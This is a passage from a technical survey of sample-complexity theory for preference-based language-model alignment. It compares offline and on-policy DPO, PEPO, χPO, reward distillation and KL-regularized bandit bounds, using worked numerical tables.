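up to logarithms. C is the largest ratio of π*(a|x) to the data policy's probability for the same response. The second expression gives a near-linear rate in 1/ε, and the method needs to know neither the data policy nor its coverage. The factor A² makes both bounds uninformative for text. The theory also calls for many policies: with one prompt, three responses and a 5% chance of failure, it sets L to 19.

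In their experiments on UltraFeedback, two or three policies were enough. DPO's win rate against the initial model rose for a few epochs and then fell sharply, while PEPO's rose and levelled off. The next table gives each method's win rate on AlpacaEval 2 at its best epoch.

| Initial model | PEPO | χPO | DPO with supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8 billion parameters | 76.1% | 70.7% | 69.7% |
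| Mistral, 7 billion parameters | 87.2% | 82.8% | 72.4% |

The standard errors are between 1.2 and 1.6 points, so PEPO's lead over χPO is larger than the noise. However, the comparison uses data that violate χPO's main assumption, and Barla and colleagues report that the gap is smaller when π₀ generates the responses. PEPO's win rates also come from a version that needs less computation because it combines the policies token by token, and the theorem does not cover that version.

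### Near-linear rates without new data

Offline learning can achieve a near-linear rate without an ensemble. Zhao and colleagues, in their paper on f-divergences, were the first to prove a near-linear offline rate under single-policy coverage. Their learner observes numerical rewards for responses from π₀. It fits a reward function by least squares, subtracts a term b(x,a) that is large where the data are scarce, and returns the optimal policy for the lowered reward under the KL penalty.

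The proof mirrors the one for optimism. The error Δ in the lowered reward is never positive, so among the policies between π* and the learned one, the average of Δ² is highest at π* itself:

J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ η · E_{a∼π*}[Δ²] ≤ 4η · E_{a∼π*}[b²].

Pessimism makes the bound depend on error under the target policy, which a good dataset already covers, whereas optimism makes it depend on error under the learned policy, from which an online learner can sample. With pessimism, the sample complexity is of order η·D*²·log N/ε. Here D² is the maximum of a coverage term over all responses, and D*² is the average of the same kind of term over responses from π*. Zhao and colleagues extend the result to preferences under the Bradley–Terry model.

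Wu and colleagues omit pessimism here too. Their offline learner fits a reward to a fixed set of comparisons and returns the optimal policy for it. Their theorem requires

6η · e^(2η+1) · C₀ · log(N/δ) / ε

labels, where C₀ measures how well the dataset covers pairs of responses from π₀. They describe this as single-policy coverage, but the policy that the data must cover is π₀, and the factor e^(2η+1) accounts for the distance between π₀ and π*. They also define C₀ by the frequencies in the actual dataset, so it is infinite if the data lack any response that π₀ can produce. For text this is always the case, and the theorem is useful only if one replaces these frequencies by the probabilities of the policy that generated the data. C₀ is then 1 for data from π₀.

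For general preferences, Wu and colleagues prove the first offline rate of 1/ε, with a factor of order η³e^(8η). Huang and colleagues show that, without a penalty, covering only the equilibrium policy is not enough, because the learner must also know how that policy fares against opponents the data may not cover. The two results are compatible because the exponential factor goes to infinity as the penalty vanishes.

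The next table applies the near-linear bounds to the example with responses A, B and C. At η = 5, the regularized optimal policy answers B 99% of the time. The last column gives the factor that multiplies 1/ε, omitting constants and logarithms, including log N.

| Offline learner | Feedback | Factor | Value at η = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pessimism, all-policy coverage | Rewards | ηD² | 5,000 |
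| Pessimism | Rewards | ηD*² | 13 |
| PEPO | Preferences | ηC·e^(R_max)·SA² | 300 |
| No pessimism, bounded policy ratios | Preferences | η·e^(2η) | 110,000 |

At η = 1, the last factor is only 7.4, so with a strong penalty even a learner without pessimism has a good guarantee.

### Moving coverage from the data into the objective

Some penalties remove coverage from the sample complexity altogether. Zhao and colleagues show this for f-divergences in which f is strongly convex, such as the χ²-divergence. With z = π/π₀, the objective is the average of z·r − f(z)/η over responses from π₀. If f curves upwards by at least α everywhere, the standard argument for strongly concave objectives gives

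gap ≤ (η/2α) · E_{a∼π₀}[Δ²].

The error is now an average over π₀, the source of the data, so about η·log N/(αε) samples are enough, with no coverage coefficient and no pessimism. The KL divergence corresponds to f(z) = z log z, whose curvature is 1/z. This curvature becomes small when a policy makes a response much more common than π₀ does, which is where coverage is poor.

This does not make learning from poor data easier, because the objective now penalizes poorly covered policies. If the goal is to maximize reward alone, the χ² penalty on the target policy is about C(π*)/η, so η must be about C(π*)/ε to keep the penalty below ε. Substituting this into the η/ε sample bound gives C(π*)/ε² samples, the same dependence on coverage and ε as in χPO's bound.

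The penalty can also use the KL divergence in the other direction, from π₀ to π. *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability* (2026) proves a 1/ε rate for that objective, again using pessimism and requiring coverage of only the target policy.

### The best possible offline rate for a finite set of responses

In *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization*, Ji, Di and colleagues (2026) determine how fast the gap can shrink under the usual KL penalty when the rewards of different responses need not be related. There are S prompts and A possible responses to each, and C is the largest ratio π*(a|x)/π₀(a|x). The feedback is a noisy numerical reward whose mean is between 0 and 1. Their learner averages the observed rewards of each response, subtracts a term proportional to one over the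 square root of the number of observations, and returns the optimal policy for these reduced averages.

Up to logarithms, the gap after n samples is of order

- √(SAC/n) while n is below about η²SAC, and
- ηSAC/n once n exceeds about η²SAC.

The following table uses S = A = 10, C = 5 and η = 10, with all other constants equal to 1. SAC is then 500, and the change comes at 50,000 samples.

| Samples n | √(SAC/n) | ηSAC/n | Rate that applies |
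|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.32 | 1 | 1/√n |
| 50,000 | 0.1 | 0.1 | both |
| 500,000 | 0.032 | 0.01 | 1/n |
| 5,000,000 | 0.01 | 0.001 | 1/n |

Reaching a gap of 0.01 takes 500,000 samples, whereas the slower rate would require 5 million. The rate always changes at a gap of about 1/η. Coverage multiplies the sample count both above and below that gap.

Ji and colleagues prove lower bounds that match the upper bounds up to logarithmic factors, but the constants are large. With ten responses, the explicit conditions for the lower bound of order √(SAC/n) can hold only if η is above about 430. In this setting, the upper bound improves on the general result of Zhao and colleagues by a factor of SA, which is 100 in the example.

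Under a strong penalty, the factor A arises because π* spreads its probability over many responses, and small errors on all of them add up. The factor is more surprising under a weak penalty, since the known rate for plain reward, √(SC/n), doesn't include it. The difference arises because C is smaller when π* splits its probability among tied responses. Suppose π₀ is uniform over nine responses and three of them are equally good. A policy that always picks the same one of the three has C = 9. Even a very weak KL penalty makes π* choose all three with equal probability, which gives C = 3. The learner's task is hardly any easier, so the bound needs a factor of A to compensate for the smaller C.

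These optimal rates apply to learning from observed rewards. PEPO's bound for learning from preferences is larger by a factor of about A·e^(R_max). Barla and colleagues cite a conjecture that the exponential part is unavoidable offline. If the conjecture holds, a wide reward range gives online learning an advantage that does not depend on ε. SE-POPO reduces the exponential factor to R_max⁷ by repeatedly choosing a better response to compare against, which a learner with a fixed dataset cannot do.

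## On-policy DPO and coverage that improves with each batch

In the bounds so far, coverage is a fixed property of π₀, of a dataset or of a class of policies. During online training, however, the policy that generates the data changes, and so does its coverage of the target. Kim and colleagues track this change across rounds for on-policy DPO without an exploration bonus, and compare the number of labels it needs with a lower bound that applies to every offline learner. In each round, their learner draws n pairs of responses from the current policy, obtains a label for each pair and minimizes the DPO loss on that batch alone. The reference policy remains π₀ throughout.

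### The policy class and its coverage

Each response has a vector φ(x,a) of d features, with length at most 1. The learner chooses among the policies

π_θ(a|x) ∝ π₀(a|x) · exp(θᵀφ(x,a)),

where the parameter vector θ has length at most R. This is the linear softmax class. It resembles a language model in which training changes only the last layer, and it makes the DPO loss convex. Setting θ = 0 gives π₀. The target π* has parameters θ*, which equal η times the weights of a linear reward, so a weaker penalty puts the target further from π₀.

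The error ε is the distance between the learned parameters and θ*, not a loss of reward. Kim and colleagues follow *Beyond RLHF* (2025) here, which treats alignment as learning the distribution π*.

A comparison gives information about θ only if the two responses have different features. The feature covariance V(π) measures how much the features vary among a policy π's responses to the same prompt, averaged over prompts. The coverage coefficient of π is the smallest C for which V(π*) is at most C times V(π) in every direction.

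In the earlier example, π₀ produces the better response B with probability 0.001 and A otherwise, with η = 10 and a reward advantage of 1. A single feature, equal to 1 for B and 0 for A, is enough. Its variance is 0.001 under π₀ and 0.042 under π*, so π₀ has a coverage coefficient of 42. This is much smaller than the probability ratio for B, which is 957 times as likely under π* as under π₀.

Local coverage C(r) is the largest coefficient of any policy whose parameters lie within distance r of θ*. It equals 1 at r = 0 and never exceeds e^(2r). The main theorem uses C = C(R), which can be much larger than the coefficient of π₀ because it includes policies that overshoot the target. In the example, where θ* = 10, the policy with θ = 20 is as far from the target as π₀, but it produces A only about twice in a million responses, and its coefficient is about 20,000.

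### How one batch improves the next

Suppose the current parameters are within r of θ*. The error after the next batch follows in four steps:

1. Maximum likelihood predicts the outcomes of comparisons between responses from the current policy with a mean squared error of order d/n, up to logarithms.
2. Dividing by the slope of the sigmoid turns this into an error in reward differences, at the cost of a factor of e^(4R/η).
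3. The squared error in the difference between two independent responses averages twice the variance of the error for one response. That variance depends only on V of the current policy and on the direction in which θ is wrong.
4. Under π*, the variance is at most C(r) times as large. Dividing by λ, the smallest variance of the features in any direction under π*, gives the squared distance from θ*.

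The new distance r′ therefore satisfies

r′² ≤ A · C(r) / n, with A = 52 · e^(4R/η) · η² · d/λ,

up to a logarithm. A smaller r makes C(r) smaller, which makes the next r′ smaller still. Kim and colleagues call this the coverage improvement principle.

The table shows this bound iterated with R = 5, η = 10 and the worst possible local coverage, e^(2r). Batch sizes are in multiples of A.

| Batch size n/A | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
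|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 5 | 5.2 | – | – | – | – |
| 1,000 | 5 | 4.7 | 3.5 | 1.0 | 0.086 | 0.034 |
| 4,000 | 5 | 2.3 | 0.17 | 0.019 | 0.016 | 0.016 |

With the smallest batch, the bound after one round is larger than the starting distance, so the argument guarantees no improvement, however many rounds follow. With a batch only a quarter larger, the error falls until it reaches a statistical floor of about √(A/n). At that floor, C(r) is close to 1 and only a larger batch reduces the error further. The general theorem bounds the error after K rounds by the larger of this floor and R·q^K. The factor q can be any number below 1, but a smaller q requires a larger batch.

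The two-response example shows what changes in the data. The next table gives the expected result of a batch of 50,000 labels from several policies, calculated with the slope of the sigmoid at a reward difference of 1.

| Sampling policy | Frequency of B | Pairs containing both responses | Standard error of the new θ |
|---|---|---|---|
| θ = 0 (π₀) | 0.1% | 100 | 2.3 |
| θ = 7.7 | 69% | 21,400 | 0.15 |
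| θ = 10 (π*) | 96% | 4,150 | 0.35 |
| θ = 12.3 | 99.5% | 450 | 1.1 |

After the first batch, the estimate is typically about 2.3 too low or too high. The second batch contains more useful pairs than the first in both cases, but far fewer when the estimate is too high than when it is too low. Within a few rounds the standard error settles near 0.35. An offline learner sampling from π₀ would need about 2.1 million labels to match that. This is 42 times the size of one batch, and 42 is the coverage coefficient of π₀.

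The policy with θ = 7.7 produces more informative pairs than π* does because it generates the two responses more evenly, so sampling from π* is not the best way to learn it. On-policy DPO works because the current policy soon produces good enough comparisons.

### The number of labels offline and online

For offline learning, Kim and colleagues prove a minimax lower bound, which limits what any method can achieve on the hardest problem in a given class. Their construction has one prompt and d + 1 responses with unrelated features. π₀ almost always produces the same response and produces each of the others with probability e^(1−R), while the target is nearly uniform. Many targets are possible, and they differ only slightly, in how they rank the rare responses. Pairs from π₀ seldom contain a rare response, so the learner can't identify the right target from the labels until n is of order C/ε².

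The corresponding counts are:

- offline, at least order C/ε²;
- on-policy DPO, at most order max(R²/ε², C·ln(R/ε)), up to logarithms.

The following table uses C = 1,000 and R = 5, with all constants equal to 1.

| Error ε | Offline: C/ε² | R²/ε² | C·ln(R/ε) | Online: the larger | Offline/online |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4,000 | 100 | 2,300 | 2,300 | 1.7 |
| 0.1 | 100,000 | 2,500 | 3,900 | 3,900 | 26 |
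| 0.01 | 10,000,000 | 250,000 | 6,200 | 250,000 | 40 |

At ε = 0.1, on-policy DPO needs about 3,900 labels and offline learning about 100,000. In their introduction, Kim and colleagues give the online count as C·ln(1/ε), which omits the term R²/ε². In this example, this form is misleading once ε is below about 0.08. It can't hold for every ε because even labels on responses from π* reduce the error only as 1/√n. The error falls exponentially in the number of rounds only until it reaches the floor set by the batch size.

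They also describe the difference between the two methods as "an exponential separation in overhead", because coverage multiplies 1/ε² offline but only ln(R/ε) online. As ε shrinks, however, the ratio between the total label counts levels off at C/R², which is 40 here.

The advantage may be larger than 40, because the proof of the lower bound generates labels as if η were 1, while the online count assumes η is about R. The larger η makes reward differences smaller by a factor of R for the same difference in θ, so each label carries less information. With this correction, the same argument gives an offline lower bound of R²C/ε², and the ratio levels off at C.

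The online count also has a hidden logarithmic factor. If all batches are the same size, each must be large enough for the final accuracy, and at ε = 0.1 the total is about 3.9 rounds of 2,500 labels, or 9,800. Kim and colleagues show how to avoid this factor when C(r) grows faster than r². The learner starts with a large batch to overcome poor coverage, shrinks the next ones, and finishes with a large batch for precision. The total is then on the order of the first and last batches combined, and the number of rounds no longer depends on ε.

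The comparison with 1/ε² can give the impression that only the online method has a fast rate. This depends on measuring error as a distance between parameters. For policies in this class, KL(π‖π*) is at most the squared distance from θ*, so parameter error ε guarantees a KL error of δ = ε². In terms of δ, the counts become

- offline, C/δ;
- online, max(R²/δ, C·ln(R/√δ)).

The online and offline bounds are both near-linear in 1/δ. Kim and colleagues prove the offline lower bound directly for KL error, with the two policies in the opposite order, and cite a nearly matching upper bound from *Beyond RLHF*. When data is collected online, C no longer multiplies 1/δ. Dividing δ by η gives the gap in regularized value. For η of order R, the online count is then about η/gap plus a coverage term, the same additive form as in two-stage sampling.

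### What the comparison assumes

The learner still needs a first batch of order C from π₀, and in the worst case C grows exponentially with R. If rewards differ by at most 1, R has to be about η/2, and the limit e^(2R) becomes e^η. Online DPO without a bonus can therefore still have an exponential delay, even when coverage improves with each batch. But poor coverage then increases the number of samples needed only at the start, instead of at every level of accuracy.

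An experimental result in *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice* (Sun et al., 2026) is consistent with this. Sun et al. divide alignment into an early stage, which benefits from diverse data, and a later stage, which favours high-quality data, and test this division on five language models. On-policy responses from an untrained model may not be diverse enough for the early stage.

The minimum variance λ can also be very small. Because feature vectors have length at most 1, λ cannot exceed 1/d, so the factor d/λ in A is at least d². With 4,000 features, d² is 16 million. The variance λ shrinks further as π* becomes more deterministic. In the two-response example, it falls from 0.042 at η = 10 to 0.000002 at η = 20, where π* almost always answers B.

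Together with the numerical constants, this makes the bound useless for choosing a batch size. With ten features, λ = 0.1, C = 1,000 and η = R, the bound requires at least 280 million labels in the first batch, before including the logarithm. The figures of 3,900 and 100,000 show how the two counts scale, not how many labels a training run would use.

Bounded rewards limit the factor e^(4R/η). Kim and colleagues assume that η is of order R and note that implementations typically set η between 10 and 100. If R/η is large and η exceeds 4, on-policy DPO still has the better bound, but only when ε is exponentially small in R/η.

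Finally, the labels must follow the Bradley–Terry model for the true reward. If they come from another language model, on-policy DPO converges to that model's preferences. If no reward fits the labels, the iteration may not converge. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem mainly for identity preference optimization (IPO), a relative of DPO that scores a response by its chance of beating the responses in the data. It proves that highly on-policy training can oscillate when preferences are cyclic and can collapse onto a few responses when preferences are strongly ordered. It finds similar behaviour for DPO.

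Their formula for the IPO optimum makes the oscillation easy to check. For the earlier cycle of preferences among three responses, with a uniform π₀ as the fixed reference, sampling each round from the latest policy moves the policies away from the uniform equilibrium whenever η is above about 10.4, even with unlimited labels. The coverage argument relies on every batch leading DPO towards the same π*, which happens under the Bradley–Terry model but not with cyclic preferences, where the target changes whenever the sampling policy does.

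### Choosing informative comparisons in advance

A learner can avoid the large first batch if it can choose responses that π₀ would rarely produce. Kim and colleagues use optimal experimental design, a branch of statistics about choosing measurements that make later predictions as precise as possible. A G-optimal design minimizes the largest prediction variance over all possible inputs. Kiefer and Wolfowitz proved in 1960 that the smallest achievable maximum, in suitable units, equals the number of features d.

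Comparisons call for a modified design, because they reveal only differences between responses to the same prompt. The preferential design has three parts:

1. For each prompt, find a distribution over responses that minimizes the largest variance, after subtracting the average features for that prompt.
2. With these centred features, find a G-optimal design over prompts and responses together, and keep only its frequencies for the prompts.
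3. Draw prompts with those frequencies, and draw responses from the distributions found for each prompt.

The largest variance under the combined design is at most d². It is an open question whether a better choice of prompts could reduce this variance to order d.

The learner then runs two rounds of DPO. In each, half of the sampling distribution comes from the design and half from the current policy. After the first round, the design half ensures that no response is much less likely under the new policy than under π*. The policy half of the second batch therefore covers π* well, and the second fit is accurate on responses that π* is likely to produce. About dR²/ε² labels are enough when ε is below order 1/d and η is of order R. Neither C nor λ appears in the bound, but ε now measures the error weighted by V(π*), which gives less weight to directions where responses from π* hardly vary.

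In the two-response example, the design produces A and B equally often. Mixing it with π₀ raises the frequency of B in the first round from 0.1% to 25%, and the share of pairs containing both responses from 0.2% to 38%. For text, the design can require answers that π₀ almost never generates, and someone has to find or write them. The algorithm also needs a separate optimization over all possible responses for every prompt.

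Other methods apply optimal design to responses that already exist. *Optimal Design for Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2024) uses the Kiefer–Wolfowitz theorem to select a small set of pairs from a given collection before any labelling. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (Han, Goyal and Ma, 2026) generates a large pool of responses from π₀ and chooses which pairs to label. It proves matching upper and lower bounds on the gap in regularized value after DPO. The choice of pairs affects these bounds only through one information matrix, which measures how precisely the labels determine the parameters that matter for the final policy. The preferential design instead limits the worst prediction error on any response, whether or not the final policy would use it.

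When a learner selects pairs from a pool, it can make up for poor coverage largely by generating more responses instead of labelling more pairs. In the example, a pool of 1,000 responses from π₀ has a 63% chance of containing at least one B. If it does, the learner can use every label to compare A with B, without any online feedback. The offline lower bound requires labelled pairs drawn at random from π₀, so it does not apply to this learner. Selecting from a pool is thus a third way to obtain data, between using a passive offline dataset and learning online. It is often practical because generating a response costs much less than having a person compare two.

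### Distilling a reward model on-policy

Kim and colleagues also study reward distillation, in which an existing reward model scores pairs of responses and the policy learns to reproduce the differences in score. Each round uses new responses from the current policy but no new preference labels, so the method is on-policy but not online.

Because the scores contain no random noise, the error can fall as 1/n, whereas with preference labels the corresponding error falls only as 1/√n. Suppose some policy in the class reproduces the reward model exactly, and the learner finds a policy that matches the reward model on all n pairs. The learned policy can disagree with the reward model on only a small fraction of new pairs, of order (class complexity)/n up to logarithms. Each disagreement has a limited size, so the average error is also of order 1/n. Coverage improves as before, and after K rounds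 the error is at most of the order of the largest of three terms: this statistical error, a term that shrinks geometrically with K, and the error of the reward model itself.

Reaching an error of ε therefore takes about 1/ε scored pairs instead of 1/ε² labelled ones. This doesn't make the sample complexity in preference labels near-linear in 1/ε, because the count excludes the labels needed to train an accurate reward model. More distillation cannot correct the reward model's errors.

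The reference policy also matters. REBEL, an existing distillation method, penalizes distance from the previous round's policy instead of from π₀. If each round reaches its optimum, the policy after K rounds is proportional to π₀·exp(Kηr). In the two-response example with η = 2, the intended target gives B 0.7% of the time, while REBEL's policy gives B 96% of the time after five rounds and 99.9998% after ten. Kim and colleagues consider this a flaw and propose either keeping π₀ as the reference or keeping the previous policy but subtracting the reward already incorporated into it.

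Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, make the opposite recommendation, which is to reset the reference to the latest policy. Their goal is to maximize plain reward, not to learn π*, for which resetting works poorly. They show that policy-gradient training with a fixed reference can make the best responses exponentially rare while the average reward is still rising. This can happen even with exact gradients and an initial model that produces a best response at least a sixth of the time. Resetting allows a strong penalty in each round without limiting the total improvement. They prove that an on-policy version of REBEL with such resets reaches near-optimal reward, and that the samples and gradient steps it needs are polynomial in the initial model's coverage.

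### Experiments

The summarization experiments start from a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model and use Reddit posts from the TL;DR dataset. In each of five rounds, the current policy generates two summaries of every post, and a 6.9-billion-parameter reward model supplies the preference. Offline DPO instead trains for five epochs on the pairs from the first round. Averaged over five runs, on-policy DPO improves substantially in reward and win rate against the initial model. Offline DPO levels off early and gets worse after its first epoch.

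On-policy DPO receives a fresh set of labels in each of five rounds, while the offline learner trains on one set five times. Some of the difference may therefore come from the additional labels rather than from better coverage. A test of the theory would also give the offline learner five sets of pairs from π₀, and would vary the batch size to look for the threshold.

For general chat, Kim and colleagues train Llama 3 8B Instruct on prompts from UltraFeedback, and another 8-billion-parameter model provides the rewards. The table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, where the initial model scores 32.0%. The offline figures are from the third epoch for the first two methods and the fifth for REBEL.

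| Method | Offline | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 41.3% | 39.8% | 43.2% | 45.4% | – | – |
| Preference distillation, reference π₀ | 36.5% | 37.9% | 41.4% | 44.0% | – | – |
| REBEL | 33.9% | 40.8% | 43.0% | 43.8% | 43.6% | 42.9% |
| REBEL with the absorbed reward subtracted | – | 39.0% | 42.2% | 42.7% | 43.9% | 44.1% |

Only rounds 2 and 3 can benefit from improved coverage, because the responses in round 1 come from the initial model. On-policy DPO's win rate rises by 7.9 points in round 1, then by 3.3 and 2.3 points (5.6 in total) in the next two rounds, and finishes 4.2 points above offline DPO's. The shrinking gains are compatible with an error that falls geometrically, but many other learning curves have the same shape, and win rate doesn't measure distance from π*. On-policy DPO's advantage is less consistent on academic benchmarks.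 Offline DPO scores higher on TruthfulQA (57.2% to 55.5%) and the ARC science questions (65.6% to 64.5%), while on-policy DPO is slightly ahead on the GSM8K mathematics problems.

REBEL's decline after round 3 is consistent with the prediction that its policy degenerates, but it is weak evidence for the proposed cause. The drop is only 0.9 points, and the results table gives no standard errors. The penalty weight is 10⁻⁶ in round 1, 10⁻⁴ in round 2 and 10⁻² from round 3 on. If every round reached its optimum, the values of η would add up to about 1,010,100 by round 3, and the last two rounds would add only 200. Compounding would then have caused the collapse in round 1, well before the win rate began to fall.

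## How the rate depends on the measure of error

Kim and colleagues' offline sample count is C/ε² for an error ε in the parameters and C/δ for an error δ in KL divergence, with the same data and learner in both cases. The rate is slower than near-linear when error is measured in plain reward, and much faster when it is measured only by the choice of a single best response.

The two-response example with a uniform π₀ and a reward advantage of 1 shows how much these rates can differ. The table gives approximate average errors after n labels on pairs that contain both responses. In the last two columns, the learner always gives the response that won more comparisons.

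| Labels n | Standard error of the advantage | Regularized gap at η = 1 | Loss of reward, advantage 1 | Loss of reward, hardest advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.45 | 0.02 | 0.007 | 0.068 |
| 100 | 0.23 | 0.005 | 0.0000005 | 0.034 |
| 400 | 0.11 | 0.00125 | below 10⁻²⁰ | 0.017 |

For each n, the last column uses the advantage that makes the average loss largest, which is an advantage of about 1.5/√n. Each fourfold increase in n quarters the regularized gap and halves this worst-case loss, while the loss at an advantage of 1 practically disappears. Errors that shrink as 1/√n, 1/n and e^(−cn) correspond to sample complexities of order 1/ε², 1/ε and log(1/ε), respectively.

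### Converting to plain reward

Suppose the goal is to come within ε of the plain reward of a comparison policy whose KL divergence from π₀ is κ. That policy's regularized value is its plain reward minus κ/η, and the optimal regularized value is at least this high. The learned policy's plain reward is at least its own regularized value, so it falls short of the comparison policy's plain reward by at most κ/η plus the gap between the learned policy's regularized value and the optimal one.

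If the penalty may contribute at most ε/2 to the error, η has to be about 2κ/ε. A requirement of η/ε samples then becomes 2κ/ε², or twice that if the regularized gap also has to be below ε/2. These figures are calculated from the bounds, not taken from a separate theorem. *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits* (Ji et al.) notes that 1/ε² is a lower bound for plain reward, so no choice of η can restore the near-linear rate in the worst case.

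The converted bound can be worse than an ordinary 1/ε² bound. In the example where π₀ produces the good response B once in a thousand times, a policy that always answers B has κ = log 1,000, or about 6.9. At ε = 0.01, η must be about 1,380. The converted bound, 2κ/ε², is then about 138,000, compared with 10,000 for 1/ε².

The conversion saves samples only when κ is below 1/2, which limits how much better the comparison policy can be than π₀. If rewards are between 0 and 1, the improvement is at most √(κ/2) by Pinsker's inequality. For κ = 0.02 and ε = 0.01, η is 4 and the sample count is 400 instead of 10,000, but the comparison policy is at most 0.1 better than π₀.

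Terms that grow faster than η increase more sharply as ε shrinks. The size of the first batch in two-stage sampling, which is of order η²D², becomes of order 4κ²D²/ε². For greedy sampling, the factor e^(2η) becomes exponential in 1/ε, and it is about 10¹²⁰ for κ = 6.9 and a modest target of ε = 0.1.

Keeping η fixed avoids this growth but causes a permanent loss of plain reward. At η = 10, the regularized optimum in the example answers B 95.7% of the time. A learner that used this policy from the start would have zero regularized regret but would lose about 43,000 in plain reward over a million rounds.

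### When a weak penalty loses the fast rate

For a bandit with one prompt and K possible responses, Ji and colleagues determine how weak the penalty can be before the fast rate disappears. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and one response's reward carries no information about the others. In each of T rounds, the learner samples one response and observes a noisy numerical reward instead of a preference. The algorithm is a simple version of KL-UCB, Zhao and colleagues' optimistic method. It estimates each response's reward by the average observed so far and adds a bonus of √(2·log(TK/δ)/N), where N is the number of times the learner has sampled that response and δ sets the allowed probability of failure.

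Up to logarithms of K and 1/δ, the regret is at most of order

- ηK·log²T if η is at most √(T/K), and
- √(KT·log T) if η is larger.

The two cases come from two ways of bounding the gap in a round in terms of the bonus b. The usual argument for optimism bounds the gap by the average of 2b over responses from the current policy. The second-order argument for a KL penalty also bounds it by the average of 4ηb², which is smaller only when b is below about 1/η. A learner that has sampled every response T/K times has bonuses of about √(K/T), ignoring logarithms, so the second bound starts to help when T exceeds η²K. Before that, errors in the reward are still large enough for the policy to put most of its probability on the wrong response, and a quadratic approximation around the optimum is of little use for such a policy.

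With K = 100 and η = 100, the fast regime starts at a million rounds, when the average gap is about √(K/T) = 0.01, or 1/η. The offline bandit problem has the same threshold. A learner whose target gap is above 1/η gets no benefit from the fast rate.

Proving the fast bound also requires bounding X, the sum over rounds of the squared bonus averaged over each round's policy, because the regret depends on these averages. Along the responses the learner samples, the squared bonuses add up to order K·log T. A standard concentration inequality bounds the difference between this sum and X only by √T, which is too weak to give the fast rate. Ji and colleagues show that the variance of this difference is limited by X. Up to smaller terms, X is therefore at most of order K·log T + √X, so X is also of order K·log T.

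The lower bounds are of order √(KT) when the penalty is weak and ηK·log(T/(η²K)) when it is strong. The weak-penalty bound has an extra factor of 1/log K near the boundary between the two regimes. Each regime needs a different hard problem. When the penalty is weak, hiding one slightly better response among the K is enough. The learner cannot detect an advantage of about √(K/T), and it loses that much in every round if it misses the better response.

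Under a strong penalty, the best policy stays close to uniform. Failing to detect an advantage Δ in one response then adds only about ηΔ²/K of regret per round, since the policy seldom gives that response. Ji and colleagues therefore make the rewards of half the responses uncertain. At round t, the learner cannot detect differences of about √(K/t), and the mistakes on all these responses together add ηK/t of regret. Summing over t gives the logarithm.

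The upper and lower bounds are still far apart when the logarithms are included. The table uses K = η = 100 and sets all other constants to 1.

| Rounds T | Lower bound: ηK·log(T/(η²K)) | Fast upper bound: ηK·log²T | Slow upper bound: √(KT·log T) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁸ | 46,000 | 3.4 million | 430,000 |
| 10¹⁰ | 92,000 | 5.3 million | 4.8 million |
| 10¹² | 138,000 | 7.6 million | 53 million |

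With these numbers, the fast upper bound becomes the smaller one only after about 13 billion rounds, compared with a million if the logarithms are ignored. Ji and colleagues suspect that the extra factor of log T in the upper bound comes from requiring it to hold with high probability.

Their simulation uses four responses, a million rounds, and values of η from 5 to 500, along with a case with no penalty. For each η, they record the largest regret over many reward differences. Without a penalty, regret grows as √T after the first hundred rounds. With a penalty, growth gradually slows, and it slows more for smaller η. The formula η²K puts this slowdown at 100 rounds for η = 5, at 40,000 for η = 100, and at the end of the simulation for η = 500.

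These bounds are not useful for text because K is far too large. The explanation of the boundary is more general, because it depends only on how an error in the reward compares with 1/η.

### Learning only which response is best

*Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (Kang, 2026) proposes temperature-zero regret, an error measure that depends only on the top-ranked response to each prompt. It is the true reward of the truly best response minus the true reward of the response that the fitted reward ranks highest among those π₀ can produce, averaged over prompts. The name refers to sampling temperature, because a language model sampled at temperature zero always chooses its top-ranked option.

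Data collection and training do not change. Offline, both responses come from π₀. Online, both come from the current greedy policy, which stays random. The main assumption is a uniform margin: for every candidate reward function and almost every prompt, the best response must beat every other response that π₀ can produce by at least Δ. Under this assumption, with the true reward in the class, Kang proves that

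- offline, the expected regret is at most of order e^(−cn) after n comparisons, so about log(1/ε)/c comparisons are enough;
- online, the expected total regret stays below a fixed number, however many rounds follow.

The online result also holds for DPO, if the learner minimizes its loss exactly over the policies that correspond to the same reward functions.

Temperature-zero regret measures plain reward, for which the general lower bound is 1/ε² samples. A faster rate under a fixed margin is compatible with this bound because the problems used to prove the bound have advantages that shrink as the dataset grows, and a fixed margin excludes such problems.

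Kang's proof has five steps:

1. If two reward functions differ by less than Δ/2 on every response, they have the same best response.
2. The class is compact, so a finite number of reward functions come within Δ/2 of all the others. Only finitely many rules for choosing the best response are therefore possible, and every wrong rule has a regret above some fixed amount.
3. A reward function with a wrong rule also predicts comparisons worse than the true reward does, by at least some amount γ in expected log-loss.
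4. The chance that such a function fits n labels best falls as e^(−cn), where c is proportional to γ².
5. Online, the KL penalty keeps the probability of every response at least e^(−2ηB) times its probability under π₀, where B is the largest size of a reward after subtracting its average under π₀. This reduces γ by a factor of at most e^(4ηB). The chance of a wrong choice still falls exponentially, so its sum over all rounds is finite.

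The constants are very large even for the simplest problem, which has two responses, a uniform π₀ and two candidate rewards that each favor a different response by 1. For an expected regret of 0.01, the theorem requires about 41,000 comparisons. A direct calculation shows that 79 are enough, about half of which will contain both responses. In the online setting, the upper bound on total regret is about 900,000 at η = 1 and about 8 trillion at η = 5. Regret is at most 1 per round, so even at η = 1 the bound is uninformative for about the first 900,000 rounds.

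Poor coverage makes the constants even worse. If π₀ produces the better response only once in a thousand times, the number of labels needed rises by a factor of about 250, but the bound rises by a factor of at least 250², or 62,500, because c depends on the square of γ.

Users can also keep seeing worse responses during training even when regret is bounded. In the two-response example at η = 1, even the regularized optimum gives the worse response 27% of the time. Once the learner ranks the responses correctly, the temperature-zero regret drops to zero, but the sampled responses still average 0.27 less reward per round than the better response.

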